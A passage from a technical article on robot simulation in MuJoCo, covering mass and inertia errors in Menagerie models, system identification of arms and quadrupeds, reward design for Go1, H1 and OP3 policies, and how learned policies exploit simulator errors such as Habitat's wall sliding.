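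This shortcut is becoming less necessary. MuJoCo Warp is a newer version of the engine for graphics processors, and mjlab already runs on it. According to MuJoCo's documentation, Warp handles scenes with many contacts better than MJX does.

### A cube stuck in a robot hand

A hand manipulating an object depends on contacts all over its fingers and palm, whereas a walking robot can avoid most contacts except those at its feet. Zakka and colleagues trained the LEAP hand, whose motors they had also measured, to turn a 7-centimetre cube to a series of target orientations, each at least 90 degrees from the last, without dropping it. On the real hand, a turn counted as successful if it came within 0.4 radians (23 degrees) of the target, compared with 0.1 radians in simulation. A trial ended when the cube fell or was stuck for more than 30 seconds.

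In ten trials, the hand completed 3, 27, 8, 2, 15, 3, 4, 1, 3 and 5 rotations, so the policy could do the task, but not reliably. The mean of 7.1 is about twice the median of 3.5 because two trials account for 42 of the 71 rotations.

It failed most often because the cube became wedged between the fingers and the palm, and the policy stalled. The team suggests that more accurate collision shapes and better camera coverage could reduce such failures. If the simulated shapes fill part of that gap, the cube can't get stuck there during training, so the policy never learns to avoid the gap or free the cube. It may even learn to press the cube against a surface that the real hand doesn't have.

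The trials don't show whether this happened. A single camera tracked the cube, and the fingers sometimes hid it, so the policy may have pushed the cube into the gap because the estimate of the cube's position was wrong. Less often, the index finger and thumb locked together because the inexpensive hardware flexed. More accurate rigid shapes would not fix that, since the simulated fingers would still not bend. To isolate the effect of the collision shapes, the team would have to train a second policy with more accurate shapes and repeat the trials with the same camera and hand.

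## Mass, inertia and the accuracy of Menagerie models

How a robot responds to a torque depends on its mass and where that mass sits. The Gym bodies get their masses from simple shapes and an assumed density, while Menagerie takes them from manufacturers' design files. Design figures are much closer to those of a real machine, but their errors can still matter. When a controller used them to hold up one real arm, the hand drifted by 44 centimetres on average.

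### Masses from shapes and from design files

A rigid part has ten mass properties: its mass, the three coordinates of its centre of mass, and six numbers for its rotational inertia, which is its resistance to changes in rotation. If MuJoCo has to calculate these from a part's shapes and density, it always places a capsule's centre of mass at the midpoint.

MuJoCo Blueprints gives every shape in its Ant the same density, so the Ant's 0.911 kilograms are spread by volume. The four lower legs make up 30% of its mass. In MotrixSim's copy of the Go2 file, the shins and feet make up 6%, because the robot's heavy motors sit near the body, where the legs don't have to swing them. The Go2's shin and foot have their combined centre of mass 14 centimetres below the knee, well past the middle of the 21-centimetre shin. A uniform rod of the same mass and length would have about 60% as much inertia around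 the knee.

Some model files set the total mass. The file for the 14-kilogram cheetah on Hugging Face, for example, uses the compiler option `settotalmass`. MuJoCo works out each part's mass from its shapes, then multiplies all the masses by the same factor to reach the total. That total may be realistic for an animal or robot of that size, but each part's share of it still depends on how someone drew the shapes.

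Another option in MuJoCo's reference, `balanceinertia`, can hide an error in a model's inertia values. A real object has three principal inertias, one for each of its natural axes of rotation, and none can exceed the sum of the other two. MuJoCo normally won't load a file that breaks this rule, but with `balanceinertia` on, it replaces all three values with their average and loads the file.

A simulated object's mass can be badly wrong for years without anyone noticing, as happened in Gym's Pusher task, in which an arm pushes an object to a target. The Farama Foundation records that version 5 raised the object's density above that of air. *Fix for the collision problem in the pusher environment*, on GitHub, quotes a line from the old file that gives a sphere with a radius of 5 centimetres a density of 0.00001, which makes its mass about 5 micrograms. The proposed fix addressed faulty collisions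 that kept the gripper from grasping the object, so the error was noticed because it made a task harder.

### What a wrong mass allows

A body that is too light jumps too high. If the legs push with a constant force F over a distance d, the robot rises after take-off by

h = (F/(mg) − 1) d,

where m is its mass and g the strength of gravity. A 15.2-kilogram Go2 that pushes with three times its weight over 10 centimetres rises another 20 centimetres. Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, fixed a 4.7-kilogram payload to a real Go2. Their models included it, but if a model left it out, the same push would raise the loaded robot only 13 centimetres. Under a reward for height, the missing mass would inflate the simulated return by about half.

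The position of the centre of mass limits how hard a robot can brake or turn before it tips. If the front feet are a distance x ahead of the centre of mass, which is at height z, the back feet lift off once the deceleration exceeds

a = g x/z.

With x at 19 centimetres and z at 27, the limit is 6.9 metres per second squared. A 4.7-kilogram load whose centre of mass is 12 centimetres above the robot's would raise the combined centre of mass by almost 3 centimetres and lower the limit to 6.2. A policy trained with the lower centre of mass could learn to stop in a way that makes the real robot tip over forwards.

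Rotational inertia matters most in the air. A robot whose trunk has too little inertia can spin further in one jump, and a robot with heavy legs can turn its trunk by swinging them. If an Ant flicks one lower leg at 5 metres per second relative to the rest of its body, the rest recoils at 0.37 metres per second. The same motion of a Go2 shin causes a recoil of 0.08 metres per second. The Ant's recoil is physically correct for the body defined in its model file, so a gait that uses it is not a simulator exploit, but it has little relevance to robots built like the Go2.

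A model that is too heavy instead lowers the simulated return, because it makes a jump the real robot could do look impossible. The policy may then push too hard on the real robot and overshoot, but that is an ordinary transfer failure rather than a simulator exploit.

### Nominal models and their grades

Despite Menagerie's reputation for quality, most of its models have not been calibrated against a real robot. Zakka explains that taking link masses from manufacturers' design files prevents errors from careless reconstruction, but can't make the model match the particular robot in the laboratory.

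The library's maintainers were open about this from early on. Menagerie's README set out a scale with four grades, and older copies graded individual robots:

| Grade | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A+ | Values come from proper system identification | Robotis OP3 |
| A | Values are realistic but not properly identified | ANYmal B |
| B | Stable, but some values are unrealistic | Unitree Go1, Franka Panda |
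| C | Stable only under some conditions, with much room for improvement | Cassie |

Only the top grade means that a model is calibrated. Each grade applies to a whole model, so a reader can't tell from a B whether the doubtful values are masses, friction or something else. Of the three Menagerie robots that the Farama Foundation ran in the Ant and Humanoid tasks, the OP3 has an A+, the ANYmal B an A and the Go1 a B. A comparison of exploits across these robots would therefore mix differences in accuracy with differences in shape.

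A later README dropped the individual grades and postponed grading until a proper system identification toolbox existed. Google DeepMind released one with MuJoCo 3.5.0 on 12 February 2026. Zakka's thesis, published three months later, lists what each model's documentation contains and does not mention a grade. Google DeepMind still maintains the toolbox, and in June it fixed a flaw that had let a malicious recording run code on the user's computer.

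Some models were identified before the toolbox came out. *ALOHA 2* (2024) describes a two-armed workcell whose developers fitted its Menagerie model to 11 recorded movements by adjusting position gains, damping, armature, friction and torque limits. They don't list link masses among the fitted values, so even an identified model may have nominal masses.

Nominal models are often good enough. Playground's policies walked on real robots after training with randomized dynamics, and motion planning needs little more than correct geometry. Zakka finds that manufacturers usually report dimensions accurately and masses less accurately, especially for small parts, and that their friction and damping values are rarely useful.

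### How the toolbox fits a model

The toolbox, `mujoco.sysid`, searches for parameter values that make the simulated robot reproduce a recording of the real one. The user supplies an ordinary MJCF file and chooses which parameters to estimate, which can be masses, centres of mass, inertias, friction, armature, gains or sensor delays. The structure of the model stays fixed.

The first step is excitation, which means moving the robot so that the unknown values can be estimated. Damping, for example, can't be estimated while the robot stands still. The user designs the movement in simulation, checks that it is safe, and runs it on the hardware while recording the sensor readings. Zakka advises against high position gains for this step, because the motion of a joint that follows its target almost perfectly shows little of its dynamics.

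The toolbox then replays the same commands in simulation. If y is the list of recorded measurements and ȳ(θ) the simulated ones for parameters θ, the residual is r(θ) = ȳ(θ) − y, and the fit minimizes

½ r(θ)ᵀ r(θ),

which is half the sum of the squared errors. By default, the toolbox scales each sensor's errors by the overall size of its signal, so that a sensor with large numbers does not dominate. It treats a sensor delay as one more parameter and shifts the simulated signal in time to match.

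To improve a guess, the toolbox changes each parameter slightly, one at a time, and reruns the simulation. This gives a matrix J of how every measurement responds to every parameter. The Gauss-Newton method uses it to compute the next step,

Δθ = −(JᵀJ)⁻¹ Jᵀr,

and repeats until the error stops falling. The reruns are independent, so a computer can do them in parallel, and a fit with tens of parameters often takes seconds. MuJoCo had already offered a least-squares solver meant for this purpose, but users had to build the rest of the procedure around it.

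Each parameter also has upper and lower bounds, which can rule out a negative mass, for example. A parameter that ends up at one of its bounds is a warning that the recording may not contain enough information to determine it, or that it may be compensating for an effect the model lacks.

The last step is to calculate confidence intervals. Suppose that a recording contains only the torque needed to hold a single link still,

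τ = m g r cos q,

where r is now the distance from the joint to the link's centre of mass and q the link's angle above horizontal. The data determine the product mr, but a mass twice as large at half the distance fits equally well. The matrix JᵀJ then has a direction in which the error doesn't change, and ordinary formulas for the uncertainty can fail or give intervals that are far too narrow. The toolbox looks for such directions and assigns very wide or infinite intervals to the parameters involved. A narrow interval, however, only means that the data determine the value if the model's structure is right.

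### The YAM arm

Zakka tested the toolbox on the YAM, a low-cost arm with six joints that has no torque sensors and estimates torque from motor current. The test was gravity compensation, in which the motors supply just enough torque to cancel the arm's weight, so it stays wherever someone leaves it. Gravity compensation depends mainly on the masses and centres of mass.

For the fit, the team moved each joint along a wave whose frequency rose from 0.01 to 3 hertz and recorded joint positions and estimated torques 500 times a second. The toolbox fitted link masses, centres of mass, friction, sensor delays and armature. In the test, the arm moved to 50 random positions and held each for two seconds with a feedback controller and the calculated gravity torques. The team then switched off the feedback, leaving only the gravity torques, and measured how far the arm drifted.

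The first condition used the nominal model, which was based on the design data. The second multiplied the nominal gravity torques by 1.3, a correction the arm's designers had worked out with external measuring equipment. The third used the identified model.

| Average drift | Nominal | Nominal × 1.3 | Identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand (mm) | 444 ± 364 | 1.7 ± 4.3 | 0.41 ± 0.97 |
| Joint 1 (thousandths of a radian) | 93 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
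| Joint 2 | 669 | 2.6 | 0.53 |
| Joint 3 | 521 | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| Joint 4 | 50 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Joint 5 | 2 | 0.46 | 0.53 |

Identification reduced the hand's drift about a thousandfold. But scaling by a single factor of 1.3 alone removed 99.6% of the drift, so most of the nominal model's failure came from one overall scale error rather than many separate errors in the links. The identified model did better than the scaled one at joints 2 and 3, which drifted most under the nominal model, and slightly worse at the other three. The identified model's drift also varied by more than twice its average, which suggests that a few positions account for much of the remaining drift.

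A second test compared torque predictions on a new movement through random points in space. The peak error, averaged over five joints, fell by 34%, from 0.112 to 0.074 N m. It fell by 30% to 39% at each of the first four joints but rose from 0.013 to 0.014 N m at joint 5.

Torque errors fell by a third, while drift fell by a factor of a thousand. Dry friction probably explains part of the difference. A resting joint starts to move only when the torque error exceeds its friction, so a modest reduction in that error can keep the joint completely still. The thousandfold reduction in drift therefore doesn't mean that the model is a thousand times more accurate.

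### Centres of mass outside the arm

Some of the fitted centres of mass lay outside their links. This is physically possible only if a link is hollow or curved, and Zakka does not take the values literally. The fit was probably compensating for effects missing from the model, most likely in the motors and in the conversion from current to torque.

For example, suppose a link has a mass of 1 kilogram and its centre of mass is 10 centimetres from the joint, but the recorded torque is 30% higher than these values predict. The fit can raise the mass to 1.3 kilograms or move the centre of mass out to 13 centimetres. If the link is only 12 centimetres long, the second option puts the centre of mass beyond its end. The design values may instead be right, and the motor may produce less torque per ampere than its data sheet states. All three explain the torque recorded while the link is held still.

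They would differ in other situations. If the link's mass is treated as concentrated at its centre, its inertia around the joint is 0.0130 kg m² with the larger mass and 0.0169 kg m² with the centre of mass moved outwards, which is 30% more and would matter in fast movements. The YAM recordings went no higher than 3 hertz, and the fit left the links' own rotational inertias at their nominal values. If the real arm's motors are weaker than the data sheet states, a model with heavier links instead of weaker motors still lets the simulated hand push on other objects with up to 30% more force than the real one. A policy could exploit this extra force even though the model passed the gravity test almost perfectly.

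Oaki, Yamane and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reproducible Dynamic Parameter Identification for a Low-Cost Robot Arm* that joint motion and torque reveal only certain combinations of a robot's inertial parameters, which depend on the arm's geometry. More data of the same kind therefore wouldn't determine every parameter individually. For the seven-joint CRANE-X7 arm, they reduced a model from 65 terms, counting both these combinations and friction terms, to 39. Adding back 18 of the omitted terms improved the fit to the original recordings by at most 0.2%, but made predictions of new movements 0.5% to 5.9% worse.

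A model can predict torque well and still be physically impossible. Oaki and colleagues checked whether each fitted inertia matrix was positive definite, meaning that any motion of the joints has positive kinetic energy. Of 160 initial least-squares fits, 93 failed this check at positions the arm had visited. In such a model, some combination of torques accelerates the joints in the opposite direction. If a simulator accepted such a model, a policy might exploit it to gain energy from nothing.

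MuJoCo's toolbox can prevent this by fitting each link's ten mass properties in a form that always corresponds to some arrangement of positive masses. The condition is that the matrix

| Σ  h |
| hᵀ m |

is positive definite, where h is the mass times the position of the centre of mass and Σ describes how the mass spreads out in each direction. But the arrangement doesn't have to fit inside the link. For a leg of the MIT Cheetah 3, *Linear Matrix Inequalities for Physically-Consistent Inertial Parameter Identification* (2017) added that restriction by confining the centre of mass to an ellipsoid taken from the design drawings. Tighter constraints also gave an accurate model from fewer samples.

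Even then, the solution may not be unique. *RoboColiseum* (2026) warns that such constraints do not guarantee that the fit recovers the properties of individual links, and that a fitted armature value may compensate for other errors in the model. Kovalev and colleagues likewise describe the joint values they fitted for the miniPi as effective simulator parameters, not measurements of the hardware.

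Fitting can't correct for other effects, because no parameter in the model can compensate for them. Zakka also fitted a model of a small quadrotor to six seconds of flight and used it to design a full flip. In simulation, the flip needed a thrust of 1.5 g for 0.5 seconds, but the real quadrotor needed 1.75 g for 0.4 seconds. The main cause of the difference was that the model left out the battery, whose voltage changes during a flight.

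A well-fitting model is therefore reliable for movements similar to those in the recording. Reinforcement learning tends to explore different movements, since it searches for whatever earns the most reward.

### Identified models on a walking robot

Zakka leaves open when a better-fitting model improves performance on a task. Sobanbabu and colleagues offer a partial answer for the Go2 and the G1. They fitted the mass, centre of mass and inertia of the robot's trunk, and constants that describe how each type of motor falls short of large torque commands. Like PACE, their method replays recorded commands in many candidate models at once, but it compares only short stretches of motion. A second stage searches for walking commands that would make the next recording most informative, then repeats the fit.

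They trained policies on each model and tested them on the real robots. The Go2 had to jump 0.85 metres forward, turn 135 degrees in the air, follow speed commands, and hold a series of body angles. The G1 only followed speed commands. The table gives the error on each task as a multiple of the nominal model's error. The nominal model included the payload, so its mass was not obviously wrong.

| Training | Forward jump | Turning jump | Go2 speed | Go2 body angle | G1 speed |
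|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nominal model, wider randomization | 1.75 | 1.40 | 1.06 | 0.85 | 1.10 |
| Identified, first stage | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Identified, second stage | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.73 | not tested |

Identification helped on every task, and most in the jumps. The robot can't correct its path in the air, so an error in mass or motor strength directly affects where it lands. The results measure accuracy on the real robot, not how much the nominal model had inflated the simulated return, so they are evidence for better transfer and only indirectly for fewer exploits.

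The masses also account for only part of the improvement. In a separate comparison of motor models, giving each motor type its own constant cut the error by 45% in the forward jump and 24% in the turning jump, compared with ideal motors. Wider randomization, the usual substitute for measuring a robot, made both jumps worse than the nominal model did, because a policy that must handle many possible masses can't time its push for the robot's actual mass.

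## Menagerie robots trained under simple and elaborate rewards

If a realistic body prevents degenerate behaviour, a Menagerie robot should move sensibly even under a simple reward. The Farama Foundation has trained the Unitree Go1 with such a reward but published little about how the robot moved. Teams that train similar robots for real hardware use much more elaborate rewards, and their experience suggests which problems a realistic model does not prevent.

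### The Go1 in the Ant task

*Load custom quadruped robot environments*, a Farama Foundation tutorial, adapts the Ant task to Menagerie's Go1 one setting at a time. It keeps the Ant's reward for forward speed, bonus of 1 point for each healthy step, contact penalty and 1,000-step episodes. It cuts the weight of the penalty on motor commands from 0.5 to 0.05 and changes the permitted torso height. It also runs 25 physics steps of 2 milliseconds for each command, so the policy acts 20 times a second.

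The Farama Foundation's announcement of version 5 gives settings for two more Menagerie robots:

| Robot | Task | Weight of command penalty | Permitted torso height (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym Ant | Ant | 0.5 | 0.2 to 1.0 |
| Unitree Go1 | Ant | 0.05 | 0.195 to 0.75 |
| ANYmal B | Ant | 0.001 | 0.48 to 0.68 |
| Robotis OP3 | Humanoid | 0 | 0.275 to 0.5 |

The height limits can prevent odd behaviour regardless of the model's quality. The episode ends if the ANYmal's torso leaves a 20-centimetre height range, which rules out crawling and high jumps.

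The Go1 trained in the tutorial reaches up to 4.7 metres per second, which the tutorial gives as the manufacturer's maximum. At that speed, the robot earns 5.7 reward points per step before penalties, and more than four-fifths of those points come from speed.

The match with the manufacturer's figure is encouraging but weak evidence of realism. The 4.7 is a peak speed, and a simulated robot with too much grip could reach it by accident. The model also uses a fixed force range, whereas a real motor's torque falls at high speed. The tutorial doesn't measure the gait, such as how far the feet slip or how often the commands reverse. It reports no run on a real Go1 and no Ant trained in the same way for comparison, and it doesn't name the learning algorithm.

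A separate attempt in MATLAB used the same settings with Soft Actor-Critic. The Go1 moved forward, but its gait was rough, and the person who trained it thought it needed more training. The robot's body and the reward therefore don't determine the gait by themselves.

### What the command penalty measures

The important difference between the Ant and the Go1 is that an Ant command is a fraction of full torque, while a command in MotrixSim's copy of the Go1's MJX file is a target angle in radians. The tutorial attributes the lower penalty to the Go1 having stronger motors, but the Ant's motors are about six times as strong as the Go1's.

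If the standard Go1 file works the same way, the penalty

0.05‖a‖²

depends on the angles the policy asks for and says little about effort. The reported speed supports this reading. If the commands were torques, a single joint exerting 10 N m would cost 5 points a step, more than the robot earns for running at 4.7 metres per second.

A penalty on target angles favours some postures over others. Suppose that all four legs have a thigh target of 0.9 radians and a knee target of −1.8, which is an ordinary crouched stance. The penalty is

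0.05 × 4 × (0.9² + 1.8²) = 0.81 points a step.

Halving both angles makes the legs much straighter and reduces the penalty to 0.20. This reduction adds as much reward as running 0.6 metres per second faster, so the reward pushes the robot towards stiff, nearly straight legs. Even a perfect model of the Go1 would not prevent this. A stiff-legged gait would exploit a loophole created by the swap, which applies a penalty designed for torques to a robot that takes angles as commands.

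### How Playground trains the Go1 for hardware

MuJoCo Playground pays the robot for matching a commanded velocity:

r = k exp(−‖v_command − v‖² / σ),

where v is the actual horizontal velocity, k sets the size of the reward and σ sets how quickly it falls off. The reward is highest when the two velocities match, so running faster than the command loses points. Forward commands go up to 1.5 metres per second, less than a third of the tutorial's top speed. This removes much of the incentive for extreme motion before any penalty applies.

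Zakka and colleagues then add penalties for particular kinds of movement:

| Unwanted movement | Quantity that the reward penalizes |
|---|---|
| Slipping | Squared horizontal speed of a foot on the ground |
| High torque | Squared torque |
| High energy use | Joint speed times torque |
| Jerky commands | Squared change from one command to the next |
| Bouncing and rocking | Squared vertical speed and squared tilting speed |

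Other terms cover the height of the feet, their time in the air and the robot's posture. The penalty on jerky commands discourages chattering, whereas the Ant's command penalty does not.

These penalties have a weakness, because Playground sets a minimum of zero on the total reward for each step. However violent a step is, the penalties can at most cancel the reward the policy would otherwise have earned on that step. A short burst of extreme effort may therefore increase the policy's total reward if it leads to more reward later.

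Ending the episode is a stronger deterrent, since the policy loses all future reward. When the Go1 learns to get up after a fall, Playground ends the episode if the robot's power exceeds 400 watts, and later training adds a penalty on joint speed. For standing on the front or hind legs, later training adds penalties on joint acceleration and energy, and gradually lowers the power limit from 400 watts to 200.

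These limits are far stricter than the force range. A joint exerting its full torque of 23.7 N m reaches 400 watts at 17 radians per second and 200 watts at 8.4. If all twelve joints exerted full torque at only 10 radians per second, their total power would be about 2,800 watts.

Four kinds of policy then worked on a real Go1 without further training: walking on command, getting up, standing on the front legs, and standing on the hind legs. The robot coped with grass, concrete, indoor floors and moderate pushes. In one recorded run, it recovered from a kick while moving at about 2 metres per second. Zakka and colleagues describe these results and show videos but don't count falls or measure the real robot's power.

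The long list of penalties suggests that the designers did not expect the Menagerie model alone to prevent slipping, jerky commands or bursts of power, but it doesn't prove that these problems occur without the penalties. The team published no comparison with policies trained without them, so we don't know which ones the Go1 needed. Some may protect the motors or save the battery. For example, a real robot might also be able to get up by throwing its legs about at 1,000 watts, at the risk of damage, in which case the movement would not be a simulator exploit.

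Designers also copy rewards from one another. *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (2022) lists a typical elaborate reward for a walking robot, which penalizes vertical speed with a weight of 2 and rocking with a weight of 0.05. Instructables' *Dog_torque*, a hobby project that trains a Go1 for hardware, uses the same two weights. A copied penalty is weak evidence of a fault in any particular model. Unlike the Ant task, the hobby project sets the survival bonus to zero.

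### One humanoid under two rewards

*HumanoidBench* (Sferrazza, Huang and colleagues, 2024) keeps the robot's body the same and changes the reward. It sets 27 simulated tasks for the Unitree H1, a full-size humanoid, such as walking at about 1 metre per second and pushing a box across a table. The H1's body comes from Unitree's own files and its hands come from Menagerie. The four learning algorithms tested did not succeed on most of the tasks.

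Meser, Bhatt and colleagues (2024), in *MuJoCo MPC for Humanoid Control*, describe the motions from that work as jittery and unsuitable for real hardware. The realistic robot model did not prevent the jitter. But most of those policies also scored poorly, so they don't show that jittery motion earns a high return.

Meser and colleagues replaced the learned policy with a planner, which at every step simulates possible movements a short way ahead and picks the best. They ran it once with the benchmark's reward and once with extra terms for balance, posture, head height and the size of the motor commands.

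In the walking task, the H1 did well under both rewards for the first two seconds, the normal length of the test. When the test ran longer, the median reward per step fell almost to zero under the original reward and stayed at its maximum of 1 under the longer reward. When the H1 had to stand still, its average squared joint speed was 1.49 under the original reward and 0.01 under the longer one. In the box task, the original reward led the robot to move the box to its target as fast as possible, and it ended in postures it could not recover from.

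The body and the engine were the same in both versions, so neither can explain the difference. The box task had a clear reward loophole, because the test ended when the box arrived and the robot lost no reward for falling over afterwards. The walking result is harder to interpret. The planner looked only 0.35 seconds ahead, which is too short to predict most falls, and the extra reward terms gave it an earlier signal of a fall. A policy trained on whole episodes might have stayed upright under the original reward.

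### A soccer robot with identified motors

Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a more accurate motor model and also tested their policies on hardware. Their robot, the OP3, learned one-against-one soccer in MuJoCo. It is a humanoid 51 centimetres tall with 20 joints, and Menagerie once gave its model the top grade.

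To estimate the motors' parameters, the team attached a known load to one motor, moved it back and forth at various frequencies, and fitted the simulated motor to the recording. This gave values for damping, armature, friction, position gain and maximum torque (4.1 N m). The simulated motor still delivered exactly the torque its controller commanded, up to that limit. The policy was so sensitive to battery charge that a real robot could play for only 5 to 10 minutes before recharging.

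Three kinds of behaviour caused trouble despite the identified motors:

| Behaviour | Problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gaits and hard kicks | Impacts broke gears in the knees | A penalty on knee torque peaks above 5 N m |
| Leaning forward while walking | Faster, but the real robot often fell | A reward for staying within 11.5 degrees of upright |
| Rolling to the ball and knocking it in with a leg | The robot never learned to get up | Separate training in getting up |

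The penalty on knee torque starts above the motor's maximum because torque beyond that comes from the foot hitting the ground or the ball. A force range limits the motor's output but not these impacts. MuJoCo calculated the impact forces well enough for the team to base a penalty on them, but the simulated gears could not break. A gait that would break real gears is a simulator exploit only if unbreakable gears count as a physical error. If they do, a more faithful model would have to end the episode when a gear fails, which would work much like the penalty.

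Leaning forward is the best candidate for a simulator exploit, since it brought a gain in simulation, but the real robot often fell and lost that gain. It could also be an ordinary transfer failure, because a leaning robot has little margin for error and a small difference from the simulation can tip it over.

Rolling to the ball does not depend on inaccurate physics. The robots did it when they were rewarded only for goals and had no earlier training in getting up. Haarnoja and colleagues then tried a fuller reward that included a penalty for being on the ground, still without the earlier training, and the robots learned to get up and stand still but never scored. They call the rolling a local optimum, which is also how Irpan explains the HalfCheetah that slides on its back.

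Even with identified motor models, the real robots fell every step or two unless training included domain randomization and random pushes. The team also tried controlling the motor current directly, but that failed to transfer too. They think the rapid feedback in position control had been masking errors in the motor model by constantly correcting them.

The OP3 didn't chatter, but that can't be credited to the motor model, because the joint commands were smoothed. Each command was 20% the policy's new output and 80% the previous command. If the policy's output alternates between +1 and −1, the command alternates between only +0.11 and −0.11.

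With all these measures in place, simulation and hardware agreed fairly well:

| Measure | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Walking speed (m/s) | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Turning speed (rad/s) | 3.19 | 2.85 |
| Time to get up (s) | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Kicking speed (m/s) | 2.12 | 2.02 |
| Goals in 50 attempts | 35 | 29 |

The difference in goals is small enough to be chance. The turn shows that a movement can look possible only in a simulator and still work on a real robot. The robot spins on the corner of one foot, and the real OP3 turned this way four times as fast as with its standard scripted turn. It also fell in 3 of 13 trials, which the average speed excludes.

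### A physical Ant

The closest thing to a comparison between a toy body and a real one is in *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026). They built a robot modelled on the Gym Ant, at about a third of its size, and a MuJoCo simulation of the robot. The real robot weighs 1.2 kilograms, about 35 times the 34 grams that an exact copy of the Ant would weigh at that scale.

Its reward is even simpler than the Ant's. It is the distance the robot moves in the required direction at each step, with no penalties. In early experiments, some policies earned high rewards in simulation by rapidly switching their commands between extremes, which made the feet jitter. The physical robot could not reproduce this motion. This is a much clearer simulator exploit than any of the OP3's problems, and it occurred in a simulation of a real machine. Such chattering is expected mechanically when joints respond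 too easily. Lupu and colleagues present the jittering as an example of policies exploiting imperfect dynamics or contacts, but don't trace it to a single property.

In a later test, the team trained 2,304 policies in simulation without domain randomization. They ran ten of them on the robot, with simulated speeds ranging from 13 to 23 centimetres per second. All ten walked in the right direction, but the fastest in simulation ranked only sixth on the hardware. This is a small example of how choosing the highest simulated score overrates a policy, although the robot's cable also hindered some of the slower policies.

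*The Open Ant* is not a controlled comparison with the Gym Ant because the two robots have different rewards, sizes, observations and actions. The Gym Ant's policy outputs torques, while the real robot's policy outputs target angles.

The small quadruped Minitaur comes closer to a controlled test, because the robot stayed the same while its simulation improved. According to *Sim-to-Real*, Minitaur learned only a slow walk in the original simulator, probably because the simulated motors had too much damping. In the improved simulator, it learned to gallop without any prompting. Greater fidelity made the motion more extreme, and the gallop worked on the real robot.

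No published study appears to have trained a toy body and a model of a real robot under the same reward and counted the degenerate behaviours of each. Swapping the model file would not be enough, because the same formula can reward different things in different bodies, as the Go1's command penalty shows. A cleaner experiment would keep the Go1 and the reward fixed and make the model less accurate one property at a time, for example by removing the force range or setting the armature to zero. Running each policy in the full model, and then on the physical robot, would show how much of its return depended on the introduced error.

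## The argument that fidelity removes exploits

Without such an experiment, the belief that realistic models prevent degenerate behaviour rests on an argument with four premises:

1. Training finds errors in a model and uses them when they raise the return.
2. Realistic models contain fewer or smaller errors than crude ones.
3. Smaller errors leave a policy less to exploit.
4. Most degenerate behaviour comes from such errors.

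If all four hold, switching to realistic models should remove most degenerate behaviour. Without the last one, the argument supports only the claim that realistic models remove some simulator exploits, and other unwanted behaviour may continue.

### A simulated robot that slid along walls

The clearest case of a policy learning to exploit a simulator error comes from indoor navigation. Habitat is a simulator in which a robot learns to navigate 3D scans of real buildings. When the simulated robot hit a wall at an angle, it slid along the wall, whereas a real robot's bump sensors make it stop. *Sim2Real Predictivity* (Kadian, Truong and colleagues, 2019) reports that policies learned to take shortcuts by sliding. Habitat measured each step as a straight line from start to finish, so some recorded paths ran through walls and were shorter than the shortest possible route.

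The team scanned a room containing cardboard obstacles. They then ran nine policies over the same routes in the scan and in the real room, where they used a small wheeled robot called LoCoBot. The real runs took about 40 hours. The team later changed the simulator's settings but not the policies.

| Agreement between simulation and robot | Sliding on | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of success rates | 0.18 | 0.844 |
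| Correlation of path-efficiency scores | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of policies ranked in opposite orders | 9 of 36 | 5 of 36 |

With sliding on, nearly every policy succeeded almost every time in simulation, while success rates on the robot varied widely. The simulated score was therefore a poor guide to which policy was better. Turning sliding off corrected most of this. The team picked that setting by trying 22 combinations of sliding and movement noise on the same nine policies, so simulated and real success rates might agree somewhat less for new policies.

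Kadian and colleagues' results suggest that policies benefit more from sliding if they trained with it, although sliding could also make navigation easier for a clumsy policy that never learned to use it. In a larger set of scanned buildings, the three policies trained with sliding lost 44% of their average path-efficiency score when sliding was turned off, and the six trained without it lost 28%. But the six had also trained with noisy movements, which may explain part of the difference.

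Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025) provide a better test in *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* because they reran old policies without sliding and also trained new ones without it. Their simulated robot had to find the place where a photograph was taken. One version started with a vision network already trained to compare images, while the other version's vision network learned from the navigation reward alone.

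| Sliding in training | Sliding in the test | Success, pre-trained vision | Success, vision learned from reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 90.5% | 83.6% |
| On | Off | 59.5% | 54.6% |
| Off | Off | 81.7% | 31.7% |
| On, then off | Off | 79.6% | 65.7% |

With pre-trained vision, the old policy lost 31 percentage points when sliding was off, and a new policy recovered 22 of them, so most of the loss came from tuning the policy to the wrong physics. The other 9 points probably depended on the error. The version without pre-trained vision did worst when it was trained under the realistic rule from the start. Monaci and colleagues think it kept getting stuck against walls, so it rarely saw the goal and learned little about recognizing it.

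These results support the premise that training exploits simulator errors, but navigation is only an analogy for walking. Habitat's robot was an upright cylinder without joints or motors that moved forward 25 centimetres at a time. The error was in the simulator's collision rule, so improving the robot model would not have fixed it. It was also a single known error that could be switched off, whereas a walking robot's model has dozens of slightly wrong numbers, and nobody knows in advance which of them a gait will exploit.

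### Detail without accuracy

Adding a realistic feature to a simulator doesn't make it more accurate if the feature has the wrong values. Habitat could add random errors to each movement, using a noise model that other researchers had measured for the LoCoBot. Real robots move imprecisely, yet Kadian and colleagues got the best agreement between simulation and reality with the noise set to zero. They suspect that the noise model did not match conditions on their robot.

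Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Sim2Real*, found a larger effect of this kind. They trained navigation policies for Boston Dynamics' Spot in two simulations. The detailed one computed the forces on the robot's legs 240 times a second. The simple one had no leg physics and moved the robot to wherever its commanded speed would take it. On a real Spot, policies from the simple simulation reached the goal in all 15 runs. Policies from the detailed simulation succeeded in 40% or about two-thirds of runs, depending on which software had simulated the legs.

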